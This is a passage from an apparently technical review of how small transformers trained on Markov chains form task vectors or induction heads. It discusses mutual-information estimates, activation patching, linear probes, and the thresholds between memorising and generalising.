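The map of task vectors is still some evidence of separation. t-SNE does not receive the chain labels, so clusters that match the chains indicate that a vector's nearest neighbors mostly come from its own chain. The weakly clustered data sets in the proof also keep the original ranking of distances and can need nearly as many dimensions as there are points. Task vectors have only 64 dimensions, which rules out the most extreme exaggeration for a large sample. The map cannot show how large the gaps between clusters are relative to their spread, or what share of sequences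 a decoder would assign to the wrong chain. Unusual sequences are also hard to spot on it, because t-SNE tends to draw distant outliers close to the other points.

The diffuse clouds from early in training are also weak evidence that the vectors were not yet separated. When Bergam and colleagues added one point at the overall mean of 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, the clusters disappeared from the map. A projection can also miss the dimensions in which clusters are separated. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) suggests that this happened in a language model where a linear classifier identified task clusters with more than 98% accuracy. The change between the early and late maps therefore suggests that training separates the chains, but the vectors may have changed less than the maps suggest.

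Other studies have measured separation in the original space. Hendel and colleagues drew a t-SNE map of vectors from a language model, 50 for each task, and also compared the distances between the original vectors. Vectors from the same task were closer together than vectors from different tasks. *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering* (2024) applied a standard clustering algorithm to hidden states and found that the clusters came to match the tasks during training. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) defines a separability score as the accuracy of a linear classifier on held-out examples.

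### Measuring task information in bits

Gibson and colleagues supplement the map with an estimate of the mutual information between the task vector and the identity of the chain. Mutual information here is how much knowing the task vector reduces uncertainty about the chain, on average. Before the network reads anything, all $K$ chains are equally likely, so the uncertainty is $\log_2 K$ bits. The mutual information cannot exceed this initial uncertainty, which is 3 bits for 8 chains and 7 bits for 128.

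For the sticky and alternating chains, the maximum information is 1 bit. A single pair supplies 0.53 bits and five pairs supply 0.96, so more pairs can add at most 0.04 bits, however much further the two clouds shrink.

For $K$ chains, the mutual information is

$$I = \log_2 K - \left\langle \log_2 \frac{\sum_{j} p(\varphi\mid j)}{p(\varphi\mid k)} \right\rangle,$$

where $p(\varphi\mid k)$ is the probability density of task vectors from chain $k$, and the average is over chains and their task vectors. If no other chain's cloud reaches the vector, the fraction equals 1, its logarithm is zero, and the information is at the ceiling. If all the clouds coincide, the fraction equals $K$ and the information is zero.

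The calculation needs a density for each chain, and Gibson and colleagues derive it from the pair embeddings instead of fitting it to recorded task vectors:

1. They arrange the 100 pair embeddings, recorded from two-state sequences, in the matrix $\Lambda$.
2. They keep only the principal components of the embeddings, the directions in which the embeddings vary most, that together account for 90% of the variance. This leaves at most 32 dimensions.
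3. They model the task vectors of each chain as a Gaussian cloud with mean $\Lambda q^{(k)}$ and the $1/N$ covariance, setting $N = 128$.
4. They calculate the entropy of the task vectors within each chain from the exact formula for a Gaussian. The entropy of all the chains' task vectors together has no such formula, so they estimate it from 1,000 random samples of the mixture. The difference between this entropy and the average entropy within a chain is the mutual information.

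They repeat the calculation at successive points in training and find that the information rises towards $\log_2 K$. They conclude that the earlier layers construct the task vector specifically to distinguish tasks.

They report the result as a fraction of the ceiling, and the same fraction leaves more uncertainty when there are more chains. At 90% of the ceiling, for example, 0.3 bits would remain for 8 chains and 0.7 bits for 128. By a general bound, the best decoder's error rate is at most half the remaining uncertainty in bits, so it would be at most 15% for 8 chains and 35% for 128, and could be much lower. Sampling also adds some noise. By a rough calculation, 1,000 samples in 32 dimensions give a standard error of about 0.2 bits, or 6% of the ceiling for 8 chains.

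### How the assumptions affect the estimate

**Sequence length.** A length of 128 is half that of the longest training sequences. The clouds are about 2.8 times as wide after 16 pairs as after 128, so a value near the ceiling at 128 does not imply that the network can identify the chain early on. This length also makes the test lenient. For two chains drawn at random from the Dirichlet distribution, each pair provides on average about 1.3 bits of evidence for the true one. That adds up to about 166 bits over 128 pairs, while picking one chain out of 128 takes only seven. An embedding can therefore lose most of the evidence and still get close to the ceiling. The rise during training shows that the embedding improves, but a high final value is weak evidence that it is specialised for telling the chains apart. A random nonlinear embedding with enough dimensions might score almost as well, and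 comparing the two would show how much of the result is due to training.

Projecting to 32 dimensions or fewer can only remove information, so under the Gaussian model it makes the estimate too low. The projection is still useful because mutual information does not depend on scale. Without the projection, a direction with a millionth of the variance could count as much as any other, even if MLP2 made no use of it. However, the number of components needed to reach 90% of the variance can change during training, so part of any rise or fall in the estimate between two points in training may come from this change.

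The covariance formula treats the pair counts as multinomial, as if each pair were drawn independently, but successive pairs overlap. In a two-state chain, for example, the number of moves from A to B can differ from the number from B to A by at most one, whereas independent draws could give thirty of one and twenty of the other. The formula therefore includes some variation that never occurs and omits correlations that can make the true clouds wider or narrower.

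For the random ten-state chains, the error is probably moderate. Gibson and colleagues calculate that the excess chance of returning to a state falls approximately exponentially with the number of steps, so correlations between states fade quickly. The typical size of these correlations suggests that the variances of state counts are wrong by less than a factor of about two. An error of that size across all directions would have the same effect as running the test at a length between 64 and 256. The estimate is therefore better for detecting a large rise than for distinguishing, say, 95% of the ceiling from 99%.

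With 128 pairs spread over 100 possible kinds, many counts are zero or one, so the clouds are only approximately Gaussian, especially in their tails, where chains are confused with each other. The embeddings are approximate too, because they were recorded from isolated pairs. In a two-state sequence, attention layer 1 has only two positions to attend to, while in a long one it can put a little weight on many others. The estimate also uses MLP1's output before attention layer 2 rescales it and multiplies it by a matrix. If that matrix flattens some directions, the real task vector carries less information than the estimate implies.

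Gibson and colleagues leave $K=64$ out of the plot of mutual information. In that network, the estimate falls late in training because fewer components are retained, which they consider a likely artifact of recording the embeddings from two-state sequences. This is plausible, because the traced circuit also fits this network poorly, which suggests that an average of isolated pair embeddings does not fully describe its task vector. But they do not show that a better estimate would remove the fall. Their t-SNE map comes from this same network, so the clusters it shows have no mutual information estimate to support them. When they test what the vectors encode, they avoid the two-state shortcut by decoding the chain from task vectors recorded in full sequences.

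## Testing whether the model uses the vector, and what the vector encodes

Task vectors from different chains form separate clusters, and the estimated information they hold about the chain rises during training. These results describe what the vector contains but leave open whether MLP2 uses it, because an activation can contain information that doesn't affect the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) demonstrates this with probes, which are simple decoders trained to read a quantity from a model's activations. Removing features that only the probe used flipped the model's output much less often than removing features that both the probe and the model used.

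A regression can decode a variable accurately from a network's activations and still give directions that barely affect the output. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) studied a small transformer trained on a hidden Markov model, a Markov chain that emits symbols while its states stay hidden. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, a network has to track the posterior over the hidden states, and a linear regression on the activations recovered this posterior almost exactly. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) shifted the same network's activations along the regression's directions to move the decoded posterior to a chosen target, then compared the output with the correct prediction for that target. The output barely moved. With ridge regression, which penalises large weights, the error in reading the posterior was about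 40 times higher, but the error of the output after the shift was about 110 times lower.

The reason lies in how regression sets its weights. For a principal component of the activations with variance $\sigma^2$ and covariance $c$ with the target, the weight is

$$w = \frac{c}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of samples and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, which is zero in ordinary regression. Suppose one component has variance 4 and covariance 2, and another has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Ordinary regression gives them weights of 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along a direction in which the activations hardly vary. With $\lambda/n = 0.01$, the weights become 0.50 and 0.10. An accurate probe for the chain's identity could therefore read directions that MLP2 ignores, and only an intervention can rule this out.

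### Swapping task vectors between sequences

Gibson and colleagues used patching, which replaces an activation in one forward pass with the activation recorded in another. They ran the network on a batch of donor sequences and recorded the output of attention layer 2 at every position. They then ran it on a batch of host sequences and overwrote that layer's output at each position with the donor's vector from the same position. Everything else in the second pass came from the host, including MLP1's output, which carries the current state.

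If MLP2 takes the task from the average and the current state from MLP1, the patched network should predict

$$\hat\pi_n(\tau) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} P\big(k\mid S_n^{\text{donor}}\big)\,T^{(k)}_{\tau\mu}, \qquad \mu = s_n^{\text{host}}.$$

Gibson and colleagues compared the network with a mixed 2-Mem predictor, which takes its two inputs from different sequences, and with ordinary 2-Mem predictors, which take both inputs from one sequence.

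A two-state example shows why the comparison is informative. The first chain moves from A to B with probability 0.2 and stays in B with probability 0.4. For the second chain, these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1. The host is a long sequence from the first chain that ends in A, and the donor is a long sequence from the second chain that ends in B.

| Task from | Current state from | Probability of B next |
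|---|---|---|
| Host | Host | 0.2 |
| Donor | Host | 0.3 |
| Host | Donor | 0.4 |
| Donor | Donor | 0.1 |

Without a patch, the network's predictions resembled those of the ordinary 2-Mem predictor for the sequence it was reading. With a patch, they resembled those of the mixed predictor: the network used the donor's transition matrix and the host's current state, as in the second row. (One sentence in the appendix appears to swap the labels of the two patched conditions, but the main text states that the task follows the inserted vector.)

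Gibson and colleagues report the match as a similarity score,

$$\text{similarity} = e^{-D/D_{\text{uniform}}},$$

where $D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reference predictor and the network, and $D_{\text{uniform}}$ is the divergence for a predictor that gives all ten states the same probability. A perfect match scores 1. A network that does no better than uniform guessing scores $e^{-1}\approx0.37$, so a score of that size is not a sign of partial agreement.

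The network follows the donor's task, which is not very surprising. In the 2-Mem phase, attention layer 1 puts nearly all its weight on the previous state, so older states can affect the prediction almost only through attention layer 2. After the patch, MLP2 can receive almost no evidence about the host's chain beyond the last two host states.

The more informative part of the result is that the patched model still uses the current state of the sequence receiving the patch. In an induction head, by contrast, the second attention layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and collects the states that followed them, so its output is already close to a prediction for that one state. Inserting this output into another sequence should carry over the donor's current state, as in the last row of the table. The patch therefore shows that in the 2-Mem phase, attention layer 2 supplies information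 about the whole transition matrix, and later computation selects the column for the current state.

The effect also holds at $K=64$ and $K=128$, where the traced circuit performs poorly on its own. The circuit keeps only the part of attention layer 2's output that comes from MLP1, while the patch also replaces the parts that come directly from the state vectors and from attention layer 1. If the model also relies on those parts, the isolated circuit would perform worse, but the patch would still work.

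Gibson and colleagues repeated the experiment in the 1-Mem phase, where attention layer 1 does the pooling. They replaced that layer's output, used 1-Mem predictors as the reference, and got similar results. The replaced output can reach every later block, so the patch alone does not show which block reads the task from it, but the traced circuit suggests that it is MLP1.

The experiment is a weaker test of how the network handles uncertainty. With 128 random chains, a few dozen pairs are usually enough to identify the chain that produced the sequence, so the posterior is close to certain at most of the 256 positions. Averaging over positions therefore mostly tests whether the network switches from one chain to another, and is a weaker test of whether it divides its confidence correctly among several plausible chains. The patch also can't show where the network gets the sequence length, because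 each donor vector goes into the position it came from. Inserting a vector from position 10 at position 200 would test whether that information comes from the vector or the position. If the vector itself encodes the amount of evidence, the predictions should stay as cautious as they were at position 10.

### Which directions matter

Because the patch replaces all 64 coordinates of attention layer 2's output at once, it shows only that the output as a whole can switch the task. It cannot show how many directions MLP2 reads the task from, or whether these include the directions that separate the clusters most clearly.

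A narrower patch exchanges only the component along a chosen unit vector $v$:

$$\Delta\varphi = \big(v^\top\varphi^{\text{donor}} - v^\top\varphi^{\text{host}}\big)\,v$$

Emneby and colleagues tested directions that encode a person's birth year in Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They exchanged the component along each direction between two people and measured the squared error between the decade the model then predicted and the donor's decade. With the direction from ordinary regression, the error was 13.7, the same as with no exchange. A direction from ridge regression reduced it to 7.1, and one trained to change the output reduced it to 6.4.

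Narrow patches can also produce effects that the network never produces by itself. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how. Suppose donor and host differ by an amount $d$ along a direction $v_1$ that later blocks ignore, and do not differ along a perpendicular direction $v_2$ that later blocks do read. Exchanging the whole vector moves the activation only along $v_1$, so the output stays the same. Now exchange the component along $v=(v_1+v_2)/\sqrt2$:

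$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{d}{\sqrt2}\,v = \frac d2\,v_1 + \frac d2\,v_2$$

The second term changes the output, although neither direction would have done so by itself. The sequences differ along the first direction, and changes along the second direction can affect the output.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case from that work in which patching one direction in a feedforward block reduced the difference between the scores of two candidate answers by 46.7%, while patching the whole block increased it by 8%. Some researchers reply that such effects can still be meaningful. For the Markov-chain network, it would make sense to compare any single-direction result with the whole-vector patch, which at least inserts a vector that the network itself produced.

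### Posterior or pair statistics

Even if MLP2 uses the vector, the vector could encode the task in more than one way. Gibson and colleagues consider whether it is a compressed posterior over tasks or a compressed record of the pair statistics, meaning how often each pair of states has occurred.

On training chains, both could support the same predictions. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (2024) uses the idea of predictive sufficiency: a summary $s$ of a sequence is sufficient if it predicts the next item as well as the full sequence does,

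$$p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n}) = p\big(x_{n+1}\mid s(x_{1:n})\big).$$

A network that has memorised the training chains can predict the next state from the current state and the posterior. A full set of pair counts would work in place of the posterior, because MLP2 could compute the posterior from them (apart from the small contribution of the first state). Patching therefore cannot show which of the candidates the vector encodes.

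A vector that encodes only the posterior discards information that a vector of pair statistics keeps. The sticky chain usually repeats its state, while the alternating chain usually switches. Suppose one sequence contains 20 AA pairs, one AB and 5 BB, and another contains 5 AA pairs, one AB and 20 BB. Both have 25 repeats and one switch, so both favor the sticky chain by $9^{24}$ to 1. The posterior is therefore the same for both sequences, but their pair statistics differ. On unseen chains, a network needs this difference to predict that A usually follows A in the first sequence and B usually follows B in the second.

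In the pooling circuit, this contrast is a matter of degree, because the task vector and the average log-likelihoods are both linear functions of the pair frequencies. The candidates differ in which combinations of pair frequencies they keep. With 8 training chains, seven differences between log-likelihoods determine the posterior for a given sequence length, and the vector can drop the remaining 80 or so dimensions of the pair frequencies. With more than about 90 chains, the differences generally determine all the pair frequencies of a long sequence, so a vector that fully encodes either one also encodes the other.

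An average also can't be the posterior. On a long sequence from an unseen chain, the posterior usually puts nearly all its weight on the best-fitting training chain, while the average converges to a value that depends on the unseen chain. So the average can encode the posterior only in the sense that it holds the evidence MLP2 needs to compute it. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* describes a stronger property, in which hidden states are mixtures of task vectors and the mixing weights approximate the posterior.

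### Comparing linear decoders

To find out which candidate fits better, Gibson and colleagues trained two linear decoders on task vectors from networks in the 2-Mem phase.

The identity decoder scores each of the $K$ chains and is trained on sequences from the training chains to minimise the cross-entropy loss for the true chain. This loss is lowest when the decoder outputs the posterior, so it measures how much of the posterior is linearly readable. The statistics decoder has 100 outputs, one for each pair, and is trained to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the sequence's own pair statistics, counting only transitions that have occurred. It uses sequences from unseen chains because, on training chains, a decoder could recognise the chain and return its typical frequencies. Both losses are averaged over all positions.

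Neither loss means much on its own. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) argues that a probe's accuracy should be compared with its accuracy on a control task, which only the probe itself can learn. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt passed two hidden variables through a network with random, untrained weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly. A probe could succeed on a 64-dimensional task vector for the same reason.

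Gibson and colleagues therefore built two points of comparison for each decoder:

- **An optimised baseline.** They trained a simplified network in which a lookup table supplies an embedding for each pair, a plain average forms the task vector, and a linear decoder reads it. The table and the decoder learn together for a single objective, either identity or statistics. The resulting loss, $\mathcal L^{\text{opt}}$, serves as the best that an averaged vector of the same width can achieve.
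- **A cross-objective baseline.** They froze the vectors from the network optimised for one objective and trained a new decoder on them for the other. The resulting loss, $\mathcal L^{\text{cross}}$, shows how much information about one quantity a vector contains merely because it encodes the other.

They then placed the transformer's loss on a scale between the two:

$$\tilde{\mathcal L} = \frac{\mathcal L^{\text{model}}-\mathcal L^{\text{opt}}}{\mathcal L^{\text{cross}}-\mathcal L^{\text{opt}}}$$

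The rescaled loss is 0 when the transformer's vectors are as good as vectors built for the objective, and 1 when they are only as good as vectors built for the other objective. For example, an optimised loss of 0.5, a cross-objective loss of 1.5 and a transformer loss of 0.8 give a rescaled loss of 0.3.

For pair statistics, the rescaled loss was above 1 at every width and every level of data diversity that Gibson and colleagues tested. For task identity, it fell below 1 at each width, but only when $K$ was small enough. They conclude that the task vector represents the posterior over tasks.

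### How far the decoding result goes

At small $K$, the conclusion is well supported. The cross-objective baseline is demanding because a vector optimised for pair statistics already contains a good deal of evidence about the chain, yet the transformer's vectors do better. Less information about pair statistics can also be read from the transformer's vectors than from vectors optimised purely for identity, so the network is unlikely to be just storing whatever it can about the sequence.

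A linear decoder can miss information that MLP2, which is nonlinear, could use. For example, how far the share of A's in a long sequence is from one half helps to tell the sticky chain from the alternating chain. But a linear decoder trained with cross-entropy would give both chains a probability of one half for every sequence, because the average share is the same for both.

This limitation affects the identity decoder more than the statistics decoder. To the extent that the task vector is an average of pair embeddings, any information it retains about the pair frequencies is linear, so a linear decoder is well suited to finding it. The decoder might still miss frequencies encoded in directions of very small variance, because reading them requires large weights, which its 20,000 training steps may not have produced. Experiments by Emneby and colleagues suggest that a network may make little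 use of such directions anyway.

At larger $K$, both rescaled losses are above 1, so the vectors look worse than the cross-objective baseline for either purpose. This result has several possible explanations:

- The network may encode the posterior in a form that only a nonlinear decoder can read.
- It may not have memorised all its chains. Gibson and colleagues estimate that above roughly 256 chains, the network memorises only some of them, even when they extrapolate its training to convergence. The transformers in the decoding experiment also trained for 100,000 steps, a tenth as long as those in the main experiments.
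- The optimised baseline can devote its whole vector to a single objective, while the transformer has to fit the task vector and the current state into the same residual stream.

The scale can also become unstable. A vector with about 100 dimensions has room for all the pair frequencies, and the log-likelihoods are linear in them, so the chain could be identified from a vector optimised for statistics nearly as well as from one optimised for identity. The denominator of $\tilde{\mathcal L}_{\text{identity}}$ would then be close to zero, and a loss slightly above the optimised one could push the ratio far above 1. If the optimised loss were 0.50 and the cross-objective loss 0.52, a transformer with a loss of 0.55 would score 2.5. A failure to pass the threshold at large $K$ is therefore not evidence that the vector encodes statistics instead, and the results from the statistics decoder don't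 suggest that either.

Patching shows that MLP2 uses the vector, and decoding shows that the vector contains a readable posterior when $K$ is small, but these results don't establish that MLP2 relies on the same directions as the identity decoder. One could test this by shifting the vector along the decoder's directions from one chain towards another and checking whether the predictions change by the amount that the shift in the posterior implies. Researchers have tried this form of steering in other small transformers.

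## When training produces a task vector and when it produces an induction head

The pooling circuit is one way the two-layer transformer learns to use pairs of states. Gibson and colleagues find that when there are many training chains, the same architecture, trained in the same way, forms an induction head instead. This circuit estimates next-state probabilities from the sequence itself, so it also works on unseen chains. Which circuit forms depends mainly on the number of training chains, $K$, but near the border between the two outcomes it depends on the random seed.

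### The induction head step by step

Suppose there are three states and the sequence so far is A, C, A, B, C, A, C, B, A. The states that followed the three earlier As were C, B and C, so a reasonable estimate is that C follows A two thirds of the time. An induction head computes this estimate with two attention layers.

As in the pooling circuit, attention layer 1 stores the previous state alongside the current one. Position 4, for example, holds B as its current state and A as its previous state. In attention layer 2, the query at position 9 represents the current state, A, and the key at each position represents the previous state stored there. The attention weight therefore goes to positions 2, 4 and 7, where the previous state is A, and the layer averages the current states at those positions.

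| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | A | C | A | B | C | A | C | B | A |
| Previous state | – | A | C | A | B | C | A | C | B |
| Weight, induction head | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight, even pooling | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |

The two rows of weights are the extremes of a single scale. Let $u_i$ be 1 if the state before position $i$ equals the current state, and 0 otherwise. If layer 1 attends only to the previous state, the weights in layer 2 are

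$$A_{ni} = \frac{e^{\beta u_i}}{\sum_{j\le n} e^{\beta u_j}},$$

where $\beta$ is a learned matching strength. At $\beta=0$ the layer pools evenly. At $\beta=2$ the three matching positions together receive 79% of the weight, and at $\beta=5$ they receive 99%. For large $\beta$ the output approaches the observed frequencies $m_{\tau\mu}/n_\mu$, which is the 2-Gen prediction without the added ones. A feedforward block then converts the frequencies into the log-probabilities that the final softmax needs.

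In the trained network, the queries, keys and averaged vectors of layer 2 all come mainly from MLP1. Gibson and colleagues suggest that MLP1 may clean up the representation of each pair before the matching step.

Selective attention ignores most of the sequence. In the example it uses three of the eight pairs, and when the current state changes, the layer has to attend to different positions. On an unseen chain, ignoring the other pairs does almost no harm to the prediction. The columns of a random transition matrix are independent, so moves out of B or C contain no information about moves out of A. On a training chain, every pair helps to identify the matrix, and therefore the column for A. Pooling all pairs evenly keeps this evidence, but only a network that has stored the matrices can use pairs that start in other states to improve its prediction.

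### From 8 to 1,024 chains

Gibson and colleagues detect an induction head by measuring how much weight attention layer 2 puts on positions right after an earlier occurrence of the current state. With ten states, attention spread evenly across positions gives a value of about 0.1 by chance, while a perfect induction head gives one close to 1.

In networks trained on 8 to 64 chains, this measure stays low throughout training. These networks end up in 2-Mem and never form an induction head. At 128 chains and above, the measure rises steeply when the network switches from 1-Gen to 2-Gen. The switch takes about the same number of training steps at every $K$ in this range, whereas memorising takes longer with more chains. At moderate $K$, layer 2 later spreads its attention out again as the network gradually moves into 2-Mem. With more chains, this happens later or not at all during training.

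The induction head forms suddenly because each of its two attention layers is almost useless without the other. Gibson and colleagues study a simplified network without feedforward blocks, where most of the change comes from two numbers, the matching strength $\beta$ and the first layer's preference for the previous state, $\delta$. In a rough calculation near the 1-Gen solution, only the product $\beta\delta$ lowers the loss, so the loss is almost flat when both are close to zero. A more careful calculation reveals two weak biases that push both numbers up. A random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, which favors a larger $\delta$. When a position holds a likely successor of some state, that state is also slightly overrepresented in the running average there, which favors a larger $\beta$. Once both numbers are around 1, the softmax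 turns small further increases into large shifts of attention, and the loss drops sharply. The theory predicts that the wait before this drop grows with sequence length $N$ as $N/\log N$, or as $N/(\log N)^2$ when the network trains on predictions at every position. The prediction holds for networks with a learned bias for each distance, trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. It fails for rotary position encoding, which represents distance by rotating the queries and keys. With the AdamW optimizer and training at every position, the wait hardly depends on $N$ even without rotary encoding. The main transformer uses both AdamW and rotary encoding, so the theory plausibly explains the sudden drop there but does not predict when it will happen.

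### The lower threshold as a race between circuits

Gibson and colleagues call the border between the two outcomes $K_1^*$ and place it at about 94 chains. They explain it by the speed at which the circuits learn. Suppose the network's prediction is a weighted mixture of the predictions of two circuits,

$$\hat\pi = g\,\hat\pi_a + (1-g)\,\hat\pi_b,$$

where $g$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. For an observed next state, the training loss is $-\log\hat\pi$, and gradient descent changes $g$ in proportion to

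$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial g} = \frac{\hat\pi_a-\hat\pi_b}{\hat\pi}.$$

The weight therefore shifts towards whichever circuit currently gives the observed state the higher probability. The shift also slows the other circuit's learning, because circuit $b$'s gradient contains the factor $(1-g)/\hat\pi$. Suppose circuit $a$ gives the observed state a probability of 0.3 and circuit $b$ gives it 0.1. At $g=0.5$ the mixture gives 0.2 and the factor is 2.5. At $g=0.9$ the mixture gives 0.28 and the factor is 0.36, so circuit $b$ learns about seven times more slowly. If $g$ adjusts faster than the circuits themselves, a small early lead can decide which circuit dominates, even if the slower circuit would eventually have predicted better.

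Here the two circuits are 1-Mem and the induction head. The induction head takes about the same time to form whatever the number of chains, while 1-Mem takes longer when there are more chains. So 1-Mem reduces the loss before the induction head can form when there are few chains, but the induction head forms first when there are many. Edelman and colleagues had earlier found a related effect between two generalising strategies. Their networks learned to use pairs of states much faster when single-state frequencies contained no useful information.

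Gibson and colleagues located the threshold by binary search over $K$, counting a network as having formed an induction head if its attention measure exceeded 0.45 within 10,000 training steps. The lowest loss that a network reached on unseen chains dropped sharply at the same $K$, which supports this criterion. Across 16 seeds, the attention measure either rose well above the cutoff or stayed well below it. The plot aligns the seeds at their thresholds, so it shows how sharp the transition is within a seed but not how much $K_1^*$ varies between seeds.

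They also trained networks with 64 seeds at $K=94$. Some formed an induction head early, others still had none after 50,000 steps, and few fell in between. Storage capacity alone does not easily explain this split, because all the networks had the same architecture and the same number of chains to store. The split fits a race in which small differences at the start of training decide which circuit gets ahead.

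Two interventions test the explanation more directly by changing the learning speed of one circuit at a time. The first slows the induction head. Gibson and colleagues reduced the gradient on the first layer's previous-state attention to a tenth of its normal size but left the network's computation unchanged. They also trained for ten times as long to compensate for the slower learning. The threshold roughly doubled. It did not have to rise tenfold, because the intervention slows only one part of the circuit, and in the simplified network the matching strength mostly determines the waiting time. In a separate check, the change delayed 2-Gen but did not affect the learning of 1-Mem.

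The other intervention speeds up memorising. The network learns a vector for each training chain, and MLP2 receives the vector of the chain that generated the sequence, so it no longer has to infer the chain. This raised the threshold about tenfold. Gibson and colleagues checked that the intervention sped up memorising at small $K$ and did not affect 2-Gen at large $K$.

Supplying the chain's identity has a larger effect, but the result is harder to interpret because the identity both speeds up memorising and lowers the loss that memorising can reach, since a network that knows the chain can use the right matrix from the first state. At a length of 256 states, the ideal predictor 1-Mem also gets worse as $K$ grows and eventually has a higher training loss than 2-Gen. A network might therefore switch to the induction head because the induction head predicts better, whichever circuit it learns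 faster. Slowing the previous-state attention moves the threshold without changing the ideal predictors' losses, so learning speed must be at least part of the explanation. The estimates of both shifts come from four seeds, so the factors of two and ten are approximate.

### Temporary generalisation and the upper threshold

Above $K_1^*$, the induction head forms first but may not last. On training chains of this length, 2-Mem has a lower loss than 2-Gen, so the model can still reduce its training loss by memorising. As the model memorises, its predictions for unseen chains get worse. Gibson and colleagues describe this as a form of overfitting to the $K$ training matrices.

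They expect an upper threshold, $K_2^*$, above which memorising never replaces the induction head. This threshold is hard to observe because the training loss keeps falling slowly, and a network that has not memorised its chains by the end of a run might do so later. They therefore extrapolate from smaller $K$ in two ways.

The first method measures the delay between the formation of the induction head and the point where the training loss falls below that of 2-Gen. Only a network that has memorised something about its chains can do better than 2-Gen on the training data. Apart from a linear offset, the median delay over four seeds fits

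$$\Delta\tau_K \propto (K_2^*-K)^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma\approx2, \quad K_2^*\approx7{,}000 .$$

According to this formula, the delay is four times as long at 4,000 chains as at 1,000, 36 times as long at 6,000, and infinite at 7,000. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, because several combinations of threshold and exponent can produce similar curves well below the threshold. A delay that grows very quickly but stays finite could also look similar over a limited range.

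The second method counts memorised chains. A chain counts as memorised if the network's loss on its sequences is more than 0.001 lower than that of 2-Gen. Gibson and colleagues chose this margin by training three networks on an unlimited supply of chains, where there is no fixed set to memorise, and measuring how much their losses on individual chains typically differed from those of 2-Gen. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the fraction of memorised chains over training and used its final level to estimate where the fraction would settle with longer training. Above about 256 chains, this level falls roughly in a straight line as the number of chains grows, and extending the line gives zero near 5,000 chains. Removing the 0.001 margin changes the slope of the line, so this figure is only approximate.

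The two estimates are fairly close, but neither shows that a network would never memorise. A limit on storage is plausible at this scale, since 7,000 chains contain about 630,000 free numbers, roughly seven for every weight in the network. Gibson and colleagues attribute the limit mainly to how many transition matrices MLP2 can retrieve from a task vector of limited size.

### The earlier dispute over the threshold

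Before this study, researchers disagreed about why transformers start to generalise when the training set contains enough tasks. Some thought the network runs out of capacity to memorise the tasks, while others thought it learns to generalise before it has had time to memorise them.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task is a list of eight regression weights, and each sequence contains up to 16 inputs with noisy outputs. They compared the network with a memorising predictor and with ridge regression, the best predictor when the weights come from a Gaussian distribution. Below a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (about 16,000 to 33,000), training on more sequences per task moved the network's predictions towards the memorising predictor. Above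 the threshold, it moved them towards ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether networks above the threshold would memorise their training tasks if trained for longer. In a smaller network, the threshold was between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, and it stayed there when they trained for two million steps instead of 500,000. Below the threshold, the network's predictions approached ridge regression and later moved away from it. The number of steps before they began to move away grew roughly as the number of tasks to the power 0.47. Above $2^{10}$ tasks, the predictions were still approaching ridge regression after two million steps, by which time this rule predicts they would have begun to move away. This suggests a real change in how the networks learn, although no finite run can rule out a later return to memorising.

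Their evidence on capacity is mixed. Making the small network deeper or wider raised its threshold, as would be expected if extra capacity let it memorise more tasks, but widening the larger network had no effect. Stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the threshold. They also tested whether the transformer was behaving like a predictor that memorises the training tasks but stores each one as a Gaussian cloud instead of a single point. Even with the cloud width that worked best on new tasks, this predictor did worse on those tasks than the transformer.

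In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) made the case for a race. They trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of 100 items, each with one of two labels, followed by a copy of one of the items without its label. The network could either remember the item's label from training or find the item in the sequence and copy its label. It remembered labels when trained on fewer than about 10,000 items and copied them when trained on more. Near that threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed, much as it did in the Markov-chain networks at $K=94$.

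Nguyen and Reddy also derived a test that distinguishes a race from a capacity limit. Let $c_1(t)$ be the average probability that the memorising part of the network gives to the wrong label at training time $t$. It starts at 1/2 and falls as the network learns the labels. The copying part learns from the error that remains, so its total learning is limited by

$$I_K(\infty) = 2\int_0^\infty c_1(t)\,dt .$$

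Copying develops if the time it would take without any memorising, $t_{\mathrm{ICL}}$, is less than $I_K(\infty)$. For example, if the error decays exponentially with a time constant of 1,000 steps, the integral $I_K(\infty)$ equals 1,000, and copying develops only if $t_{\mathrm{ICL}}$ is less than 1,000 steps. If the network lacks the capacity to memorise every item, some error always remains, so the integral is infinite and copying eventually develops, however slow it is.

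For 500 to 50,000 items, Nguyen and Reddy found that the integral was finite, so the network had enough capacity to memorise them all. The integral grew as $K^{0.7}$, while the time needed to learn copying grew in proportion to sequence length $N$. The threshold should therefore grow as $N^{1/0.7}\approx N^{1.43}$, and in their experiments it grew as $N^{1.41}$. This agreement is strong evidence for a race in their setting, but they note that capacity may matter in others.

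Copying was also temporary in their network, but only when they penalised large weights more heavily in the attention layer than in the feedforward block. As the feedforward block slowly memorised the labels, copying contributed less to reducing the loss, and the penalty shrank the attention weights that produced it. The cause is more direct in the Markov-chain network, which loses the induction head because 2-Mem predicts the training chains better.

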